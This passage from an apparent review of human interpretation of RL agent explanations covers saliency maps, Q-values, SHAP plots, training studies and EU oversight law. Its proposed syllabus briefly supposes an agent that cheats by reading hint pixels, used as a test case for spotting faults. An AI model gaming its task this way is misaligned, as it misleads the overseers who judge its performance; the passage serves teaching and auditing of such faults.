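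The result also does not show that background mattered. Even useless predictors raise R², by an average of k/(n − 1) for k predictors and n people. With five predictors and 100 people, that is about 0.05, so an R² of 0.221 would be good evidence of a real link. However, a regression often represents a characteristic such as education by several predictors, one per category. With 20 useless predictors and the same 100 people, R² would average about 0.20. Towers and colleagues do not report the number of predictors or the effect of each characteristic.

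There may also have been little difference in skill to predict. Scores ranged from 1 to 9 out of 16. If everyone had been equally good at the task, luck alone would typically have spread 100 scores from about 1 to 10. Three of the four explanations produced accuracy close to chance for most goals, so most questions could not separate good readers from bad ones.

The time people took predicted their accuracy slightly better than their confidence did. Total time correlated with accuracy at 0.325, which accounts for about 11% of the variation. Slower participants may have thought harder, or the fastest may not have been reading. For saliency maps alone, the times for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly.

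The sample limits what the result can show about specialists. Towers and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and selected them by country, first language and schooling, not by AI experience. Participants described their own AI knowledge, and the researchers do not report how many had ever trained an agent. If five of the 100 were specialists who scored one standard deviation above everyone else, that large advantage would account for less than 5% of the variation in scores across the whole sample. The study is therefore weak evidence that general familiarity with AI does not help members of the public, and almost no evidence about reinforcement-learning researchers.

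### AI students and raw Q-values

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2021) separately recruited an AI group of 96 university students who had already sat exams on reinforcement learning and a second group of 53 crowd workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. On a five-point knowledge test, the students averaged 4.7 and the crowd workers 0.9.

Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. A single trained agent produced the same actions for all three, but each robot explained them differently. One gave reasons in everyday language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its action. The third displayed the agent's Q-values for that moment, without saying what the numbers were or which action each belonged to.

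In one screenshot, the robots are standing still and the highest of the five numbers is 2.07. Someone who knows about Q-values could work out that this number belongs to standing still, but could not tell from the numbers that a boulder was in the way.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities. Both groups generally gave the top rank to the robot that explained its reasons. The students found the robot that announced its actions easier to understand than the one that displayed numbers, but ranked the numerical robot as more intelligent. The crowd workers preferred the announcing robot to the numerical one on every quality except intelligence, for which they had no significant preference among the three robots. Across all five qualities, the students' odds of giving the numerical robot a higher rank were about 2.2 times those of the crowd workers.

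The written comments suggest why. Many students took the numbers as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm, although all three robots relied on the same one. Some expected to use the numbers to diagnose faults, even though they admitted they did not know what the numbers meant. Only a small minority worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot took the action with the highest number. Some crowd workers also thought the numbers showed intelligence, but because they could not understand them.

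The robots behaved identically, so their behaviour gave no reason to rank one as more intelligent. Participants could not give tied ranks, but if they had seen no difference, their choices should have split roughly evenly. The students were therefore mistaken to prefer numbers over announcements, and their training seems to have encouraged the mistake.

But Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions, so their study doesn't show which group would have predicted the robots' behaviour better. The students who decoded the numbers might have done very well on a prediction test, especially with labels. The groups also differed in more than AI training, since one was made up of students at a single university and the other of crowd workers.

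### Data scientists and explanation plots

*Sensible AI* (2022) notes that experience in machine learning can create expectations that lead people to use explanations too much or too little. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) observed both overuse and underuse among working data scientists. The models in that study used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, so the evidence does not come from agent policies.

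Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each used one of two tools to explore a dataset and a model. The first fits a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a reader can inspect each curve separately. The second, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the features. Everyone received a tutorial on their tool.

The researchers had built six common problems into the data and the questions. For one, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. The plots then showed a sudden jump in predicted income at 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed the problem, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. One participant wrote of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

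| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The model learned from 1994 data, which may be out of date | 10 |
| A few errors are too little evidence for improving the model | 8 |
| Missing ages replaced with the average | 4 |
| The same information included twice | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories for working hours | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under several names | 1 |

On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted a tool partly because it was popular or publicly available, but two largely stopped relying on their tool when it did not explain itself as they had expected.

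In a survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues gave about half of them plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw these plots had less confidence in the model, but they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and no less willing to put the model into use. Across all versions of the survey, about two thirds rated the model as ready for use, and few expressed suspicions about the data, the model or the tool.

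The researchers report seeing less of this bias among more experienced data scientists, so expertise probably offers some protection, though how much is unclear. The study had no novices for comparison. It shows that specialists can confidently misread plots, as the unsupported claims about saliency maps in published papers also suggest, but it does not show that they misread them as often as laypeople do.

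Data scientists who used the additive model answered questions about the plots more accurately than those who used SHAP, and reported less mental effort. The researchers had assigned the tools at random, so differences between the two groups of readers are unlikely to explain this result. A comparison between experts and novices could easily give different results for the two tools.

### Chess skill without AI training

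Knowledge of AI is only one kind of expertise. In a separate experiment, Puri and colleagues asked 40 chess players with ratings between 1600 and 2000 to find the right move in 15 puzzles. For each puzzle, a player saw either a plain board or one with a saliency map made by one of three methods. The maps explained the chess program Stockfish's choices.

| What the player saw | Puzzles solved | Average time |
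|---|---|---|
| No saliency map | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA map | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Map based on Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Map based on Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

Chess ratings give a sense of how large these differences are. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

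If the same formula applied to puzzles, the rise from 56.7% to 72.4% would equal a gain of about 120 rating points, which is considerable for a player of this standard.

One position in the same paper shows why chess skill matters for reading such a map. Stockfish gives up its queen by capturing a pawn next to the enemy king, and the SARFA map highlights the queen, a rook and a bishop. A skilled player can see that the king must take the queen, that the rook then gives checkmate, and that the bishop prevents the king from escaping. A beginner might not see how the three pieces are connected. A reinforcement-learning researcher who does not play chess would have the same trouble, despite knowing how SARFA calculates its scores.

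Despite their chess skill, however, players solved fewer puzzles with maps from either of the older methods than with no map at all. Puri and colleagues observed that maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method often confused players by highlighting pieces irrelevant to the right move. The players knew enough to find many of the answers on their own, and the highlighting seems to have led them away from those answers.

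Puri and colleagues' published results warrant some caution. They describe the maps based on Iyer and colleagues' method as slightly better than no map, but their figures show that players with these maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players without a map, and took longer. They don't explain this contradiction, and they report neither significance tests nor how many answers each condition received.

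SARFA helped chess players find a move but did not help Prolific users find a goal. The players' expertise may not explain this difference, because the tasks were very different. Each chess puzzle had one correct move, and a map that explains that move is also a hint about which pieces to use. A player can benefit from the hint without learning anything about how Stockfish chooses its moves. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the map explained one action, but users had to identify a goal.

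Puri and colleagues also tested no chess beginners and do not report whether any of the players knew about AI. To separate the effects of the two skills, researchers would need to give the same maps to people with chess skill, AI training, both or neither.

### What self-ratings can establish

Researchers still use how well people think they understand an explanation as evidence that it works. For example, *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) explains agents that play MicroRTS, a simple strategy game. It shows a graph in which each node is a quantity, such as the number of enemy heavy units, and each arrow shows how a change in one quantity affects another.

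In a test, eight experts, each with more than seven years' experience of strategy games, rated graphs of single moments of play on a five-point scale. The graphs averaged 4.63 for helping the experts understand what the agents were doing and 4.75 for being consistent with the agents' strategies. The experts did not rate a rival display, so the scores cannot show that these graphs are better than other displays.

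Zhang and colleagues also gave the experts a test with right answers, in which they saw a state of the game and chose from a list what would happen next. All eight answers were correct with the graph, compared with four of eight when the experts had SHAP values and could look back at earlier moments. This is better evidence than the ratings, but still weak. If each expert answered once in each condition, the whole difference comes from four people, and chance would produce all four differences in the same direction about one time in eight. The researchers call the results exploratory.

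One expert's experience shows that finding an explanation clear is different from knowing it is right. The graph had two arrows between the agent's heavy and ranged units, showing that each type had a negative effect on the other. The expert first took this for a contradiction, but accepted the arrows as clear and valid after the experimenter explained that they represented a choice between building one type and the other.

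But when the researchers rebuilt an overall graph of the game with stricter statistical thresholds, the arrows between these two unit types were among those that disappeared at the strictest one. The trade-off may still be real, since heavy and ranged units compete for the same resources. The expert could use the display to judge whether the idea made sense, but not how strong the evidence was.

Ratings and comments are useful for other purposes. This expert's confusion showed that part of the graph needs a better explanation. The overall graph scored only 3.75 for containing enough information, and the same expert noted that users might want to see the direction of each effect. Ratings can also show whether people are willing to use a tool or find it tiring.

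Ratings are most likely to mislead when a change to an explanation raises them and nobody measures accuracy. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested such a change, though not on agent policies. Its 128 participants saw visualisations of various models, including saliency maps, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The written explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales.

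Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not objectively measure people's mental models, so the text may have helped participants understand the pictures or only made them feel that they did. Those with the least exposure to such visualisations gained the most, and they would probably also be the least likely to notice errors in the text's descriptions of the pictures.

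## Training people to read policy visualisations

To find out whether training works, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a course in reading policy visualisations or to no course, then score both groups on maps they had never seen. A single search found no such trial, though it could have missed one. The available evidence is indirect and comes from studies in which researchers instructed participants before testing something else, and from trials of training for other tasks.

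The closest thing to a measured training effect comes from Iyer and colleagues' matching task, in which participants were 9 percentage points more accurate in the second half of the trials. Practice may explain the improvement, but the later clips may also have been easier, since participants watched them on a projector, apparently in one fixed order. There was no comparison group. The published statistics are also inconsistent, because a t value of 3.10 with 39 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .004, not the .04 in the paper.

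A proper trial would not need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given gain at the usual 5% threshold, each of two groups needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gain)²

people. Scores in the matching task had a standard deviation of 14 points. With the same spread, a trial would need about 31 people per group to detect a gain of 10 points, and about 123 to detect a gain of 5.

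### Instruction before the test

| Study | Instruction | Practice | Check of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Iyer and colleagues | Length not reported | Two trials per task | None reported |
| Anderson and colleagues | 20-minute hands-on tutorial | Three decisions | None reported |
| Huber and colleagues | Written explanation of saliency maps | Playing the game | Quizzes on the game and the maps |
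| Towers and colleagues | Summary of each kind of explanation | None reported | Two opening questions, then one per explanation |

The amount of instruction varied widely. In the study by Towers and colleagues, the median participant took 14 minutes and 8 seconds to finish the whole survey, which included four kinds of explanation and 16 questions about goals. The tutorial alone took longer than that in the study by Anderson and colleagues.

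The checks were also fairly weak. The two opening questions were about the survey and its task, and Towers and colleagues removed only people who got both wrong. If each question had four possible answers, someone guessing would have had a 44% chance of passing (1 − (3/4)² ≈ 0.44). Each kind of explanation then had its own question, but the researchers do not report how many people answered it correctly. It is therefore unclear whether people scored near chance with saliency maps because they misunderstood the maps, or because they understood them but still could not work out the goal. The researchers write that they would spend more time on the descriptions if they ran the survey again.

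A comprehension question can test whether people understand an explanation without testing whether they can predict what the agent will do. Before the experiment in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants had to go through slides about two agents that clear rubble and rescue victims in a simulated disaster. The slides told them to judge whether a written explanation was reasonable and helpful, and to work out the agent's next move "according to the explanation". A careful reader can work out that move correctly even if the explanation is false. Also asking what the agent will actually do would separate people who misunderstood the explanation from people who were misled by it. Those who were misled would answer the first question correctly and the second incorrectly.

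Most of this instruction covered the game, the screen and what the display was. The published descriptions contain no mention of practice with misleading maps, although readers most need help with those.

### Where the "eyeballs" fall

Anderson and colleagues told participants that a saliency map is "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This description fit the researchers' assumption that people who saw the maps could infer the agent's intention from its gaze. People can often infer each other's intentions this way. For example, a player who keeps glancing at a fort may well be about to attack it.

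Brightness showed only how sensitive the expected reward was to one change in an object, such as altering its health by 30%. It did not show where the agent was looking, because the agent's network received the entire game map at once at every decision, as seven grids of 40 by 40 cells.

The comparison with eyeballs can therefore mislead readers in two ways. They may think that the agent has not seen a dark object, but the object was in the network's input, and its darkness means only that one particular change to it had little effect. Removing a tank that is dark on the health map could still change the decision. Readers may also think that the agent wants whatever is bright, but an estimate of future harm to friends may depend heavily on a friendly city that the agent is not trying to attack.

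The metaphor also implies that the agent is looking at one place. The researchers could compute a separate map for each combination of reward bar and property, so a single decision with 24 bars and five properties could produce 120 maps. The same fort might be bright on one map and dark on another.

The phrase is short, needs no technical vocabulary, and correctly conveys that bright areas matter. Specialists use similar language. Iyer and colleagues write about the objects an agent "is looking at", although they warn that it is tempting to interpret Ms. Pac-Man's moves in human terms. Anderson and colleagues did not compare their phrase with another, so nobody knows whether it caused any of their participants' errors.

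This would be easy to test by having half of the participants read the original phrase and half read a literal one, such as "changing a bright object would change the points the AI expects". Both groups would then say whether removing a dark object could ever change the agent's choice. The correct answer is yes, but someone who thinks the map shows where the agent looked would probably say no.

### Tutorials that teach a model's patterns

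The best controlled evidence on training comes from a study of hotel reviews. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) taught people to tell genuine reviews from ones invented by crowd workers. Half of the 1,600 reviews were genuine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A simple model that adds up word weights was right 86.3% of the time on unseen reviews. The researchers wanted to know whether people could learn the model's patterns.

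The researchers randomly assigned 480 online participants to one of five tutorials or to no training. One tutorial listed guidelines, such as that invented reviews contain more superlatives and fewer details about the room. Three others each showed ten example reviews, chosen at random or by one of two algorithms. For each example, participants first gave their own answer, then saw the correct answer, the model's prediction, and the ten words that most influenced that prediction. The fifth tutorial combined the guidelines with examples. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

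Accuracy after the tutorials was about 60%. All five tutorial groups did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines (p = .018) and the randomly chosen examples (p = .007). Participants' condition accounted for only 3.3% of the variation in their scores. Choosing the examples carefully brought no measurable benefit, even though one of the algorithms repeated important words at intervals to help people remember them. Participants took the test straight after the tutorial, so the study could not detect any advantage for long-term memory.

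Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which tutorial worked. The combined tutorial was the most popular, and 90% of the people who took it called it useful, but its advantage over no training was not statistically significant (p = .10).

Interviews with 16 engineering graduate students suggest why the gains were small. Of the 12 who saw selected examples, seven relied only on memorised words or patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". The word "Chicago" is a clue because people who invent a stay tend to name the city rather than specific places in it, but the tutorial did not explain this. All 12 were confused about why the model had picked certain words, and they made up reasons. A course on saliency maps that only shows examples could fail in the same way, by teaching people that a bright ghost means danger without teaching them how to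 check whether it does.

In a second experiment, another 480 people all took the combined tutorial, then received different amounts of help while they judged the reviews. Highlighting important words in a single colour did not significantly improve accuracy (p = .67), but highlighting them in green for genuine and red for deceptive raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Like a saliency map made by blurring, the single colour doesn't show whether a feature counted for or against something, and training did not noticeably make up for that missing information.

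The two-colour result is not clear evidence of better understanding, because people may have become more accurate by following a good model rather than by learning to recognise an invented review. The model adds up the weights of words, so a reader can estimate its answer by comparing the amounts of red and green. Showing the model's prediction as well brought no significant further gain, as one would expect if the colours had already revealed the answer.

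The tutorials taught people which words to look for, not how to read a visualisation, and the test covered the reviews rather than the model. Lai and colleagues still suggest two lessons for anyone designing a course on policy maps: about ten minutes of examples is unlikely to be enough, and learners need reasons as well as examples.

The usual training for cluster maps is a written guide, such as the one by Wattenberg and colleagues. Jeon and colleagues found misuse that continued after the best-known guides appeared, but nobody recorded which authors had read them, so this does not show that the guides fail to help their readers. A trial could randomly assign analysts to read a guide or not, then ask both groups which comparisons a given map supports.

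### Understanding is not the same as reliance

Other training aims to change how much people rely on an AI system. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) examines how lessons about machine learning affect this reliance. How much people rely on a system and how correctly they read a visualisation can change independently.

*To Err Is AI!* (2024) proposes debugging a system as a form of training. Its stated goal is appropriate reliance, which means that people rely on the system when it is at least as capable as they are and on themselves when it is less capable. This is difficult because a system's past accuracy may not hold for unfamiliar data.

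Training could change reliance without improving anyone's judgement. For example, an auditor might review 100 agents, 20 of which have a serious fault. The table gives three possible results.

| Auditor | Faulty agents rejected | Sound agents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| After a course that teaches only suspicion | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| After a course that teaches reading | 15 of 20 | 8 of 80 |

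The suspicious auditor catches ten faulty agents but also rejects half of the sound ones, so the rejections are no better than a coin toss. Only the third auditor can tell faulty agents from sound ones. A study that tested people only on faulty agents would show an improvement from both courses, so any test of training in reading policy maps should also include sound agents, some of them with strange-looking maps.

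The choice of teaching examples also matters. All ten examples in each tutorial by Lai and colleagues happened to be reviews that the model had classified correctly, so participants had no chance during training to learn when to disagree with it.

### Explanations written by language models

A designer can put an explanation next to the picture instead of training the reader. Truss and colleagues tested explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that can process images as well as text. They gave it each picture with a description of the underlying model, its data and its performance, taken from the original publication. They asked for an explanation in six parts, including how to read the picture, what it showed in this case and what that meant in practice.

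The seven pictures covered job prediction, credit risk, heart attacks, bicycle rentals, mortality, manufacturing quality and faults in circuit boards. None showed an agent's policy. The closest was a saliency map of a circuit board, but its reader only has to check the highlighted component, not work out a plan.

The researchers recruited 128 online volunteers through Prolific in August 2026. Most had a bachelor's or master's degree, and 59% said they used tools for explaining AI at least weekly, so this was not a sample of novices. They rated statements such as "I understand how the model works" for every picture, with and without the text. No question had a right answer, so the ratings measure only perceived understanding.

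The time people spent on each page gives a reason to doubt that their ratings reflect what they learned from the text. The explanation of the circuit board had about 200 words, which would take around 50 seconds to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. The median time on that page, including entering the ratings, was 14.8 seconds, slightly less than the 16.0 seconds without the text. At least half of the participants therefore cannot have read the whole explanation at a normal speed, but perceived understanding rose most for the circuit board out of all seven pictures, by 0.53 points on a five-point scale.

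Some participants may have skipped to the part they needed, and half had already seen the pictures without text. A tidy explanation may also make a picture seem clearer even to people who barely read it. In an earlier study with 63 people and text written by an older model, the explanations almost doubled the median time per page, from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds. Perceived understanding rose by 0.43 points, not much more than the 0.35 in the main study. Truss and colleagues cannot explain the difference in reading time.

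The effect on trust is also less certain than the effect on perceived understanding. Half of the participants began with the text and half without it. In the first round, when each participant had seen only one version, perceived understanding was 0.35 points higher with the text (p = .004), but trust was only 0.10 points higher (p = .40). The evidence for greater trust therefore depends on people who saw both versions and could compare them.

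Machine-written text could still be a good way to teach people the limits of a map. The circuit-board explanation included a correct warning that the map showed where the model had found an anomaly, not why the anomaly had occurred. It also gave a figure for how much such maps had improved inspectors' detection of defects, from 82% to 93%, which is a reason to trust the map but does not help anyone read it.

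Someone who understands the method would have to tell the language model which of the agent's outputs a policy map explains and how the mapmaker altered the input, because the picture shows neither. They would also have to check the result. To measure whether readers rely too much on the text, researchers could insert a deliberate mistake, such as swapping the meanings of two colours, and count how many people notice. Truss and colleagues recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks where the stakes are high.

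### A syllabus based on known errors

The syllabus below is an inference from errors that researchers have documented, and nobody has tested it as a course. Each exercise ends with a prediction about what will happen after an intervention, so trainees can check their answers against the agent's behaviour instead of relying on the instructor's opinion.

| Map | Error to correct | What the learner predicts | Intervention |
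|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster map | Treating gaps and cluster names as facts about the network | Which recorded states an edited state will resemble | Change one feature of the game and compare the original embeddings |
| Heat map | Confusing value, preference and experience | The return the agent will collect from a chosen cell | Start the agent in that cell many times |
| Saliency map | Treating brightness as intention, and darkness as proof that something does not matter | Whether the agent's action will change | Move or remove a bright object and a dark one |

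Learners would first play the game, so that unfamiliar rules did not get in the way. They would commit themselves to an answer before seeing the result, as in the tutorials by Lai and colleagues, and state how likely they thought it was to be right. The course could score each answer with the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, while someone who says 50% always scores 0.25. The score rewards people for admitting that a map doesn't contain enough information to answer a question, so the exercises should include some maps like this.

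In the cluster map exercise, the learner receives two t-SNE maps of the same Breakout states, drawn at different perplexities, and can open the game frame behind each dot. The learner first judges which of two clusters the network represents as more similar to a third. The instructor then shows the average distances between the clusters' original 512-number embeddings, which may contradict the maps.

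Next, the learner names a cluster, for example "the tunnel is open", and predicts what will happen if the instructor fills in the tunnel without moving the ball or paddle. If the name is right, the edited state should resemble recorded states without a tunnel. The instructor makes this change in 20 states and finds the nearest recorded states for each. This comparison has to use the original embeddings because standard t-SNE cannot add a new dot to a finished map. As a control, the instructor adds the same number of bricks where they do not block the tunnel. If both changes move the state equally far, the cluster may depend on the number of bricks rather than the tunnel.

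The learner receives four untitled heat maps of one maze, showing state value, the Q-value of "left", visits and the probability of "left". The learner lists what else they would need to know to tell the maps apart, and which questions each map could answer. The instructor then adds the titles and points out a corridor that is bright on the value map but has no visits.

The learner has to say whether the agent would do well in a corridor it avoids. Suppose the value map shows 8 for the corridor's first cell. The instructor starts the agent in that cell 100 times and averages the discounted return, using the same discount factor as in training. An average close to 8 would support the estimate, while an average of 2 would show that the network had overestimated the return in a place its training covered poorly. Neither result would explain why the agent avoids the corridor, so the learner must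 propose a separate test, such as blocking the usual route.

To interpret a saliency map, the learner first asks which output it explains, how the input was altered to produce it and how the colours are scaled. The learner then writes a claim using the template by Atrey and colleagues, and predicts whether the agent will choose a different action if a bright object moves or a dark one disappears. The instructor makes each change in 50 saved game states and counts how often the action changes.

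The exercise needs at least three agents. The first cheats by reading hint pixels, and its map shows this. The second plays well without using the score, but the score display is bright on its map. The third reads the same hints from two places on the screen, which a blur map can miss. A learner who has only memorised that odd bright patches indicate a problem will judge only the first agent correctly.

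The final test should use agents and maps that did not appear in the course, and some learners should take it again weeks later. To find out which part of the course helps, a trial could compare three groups: one with no training, one that only learns the game, and one that also completes the map exercises. If the second and third groups did equally well, the map exercises would have added little beyond knowledge of the game.

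### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables those people, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 14 mentions available interpretation tools as something to take into account, but neither article prescribes a course, test or pass mark.

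These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and the safe operation of electricity supplies, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that plays Breakout falls into neither category, but an agent that helps keep a power grid safe could fall into the first.
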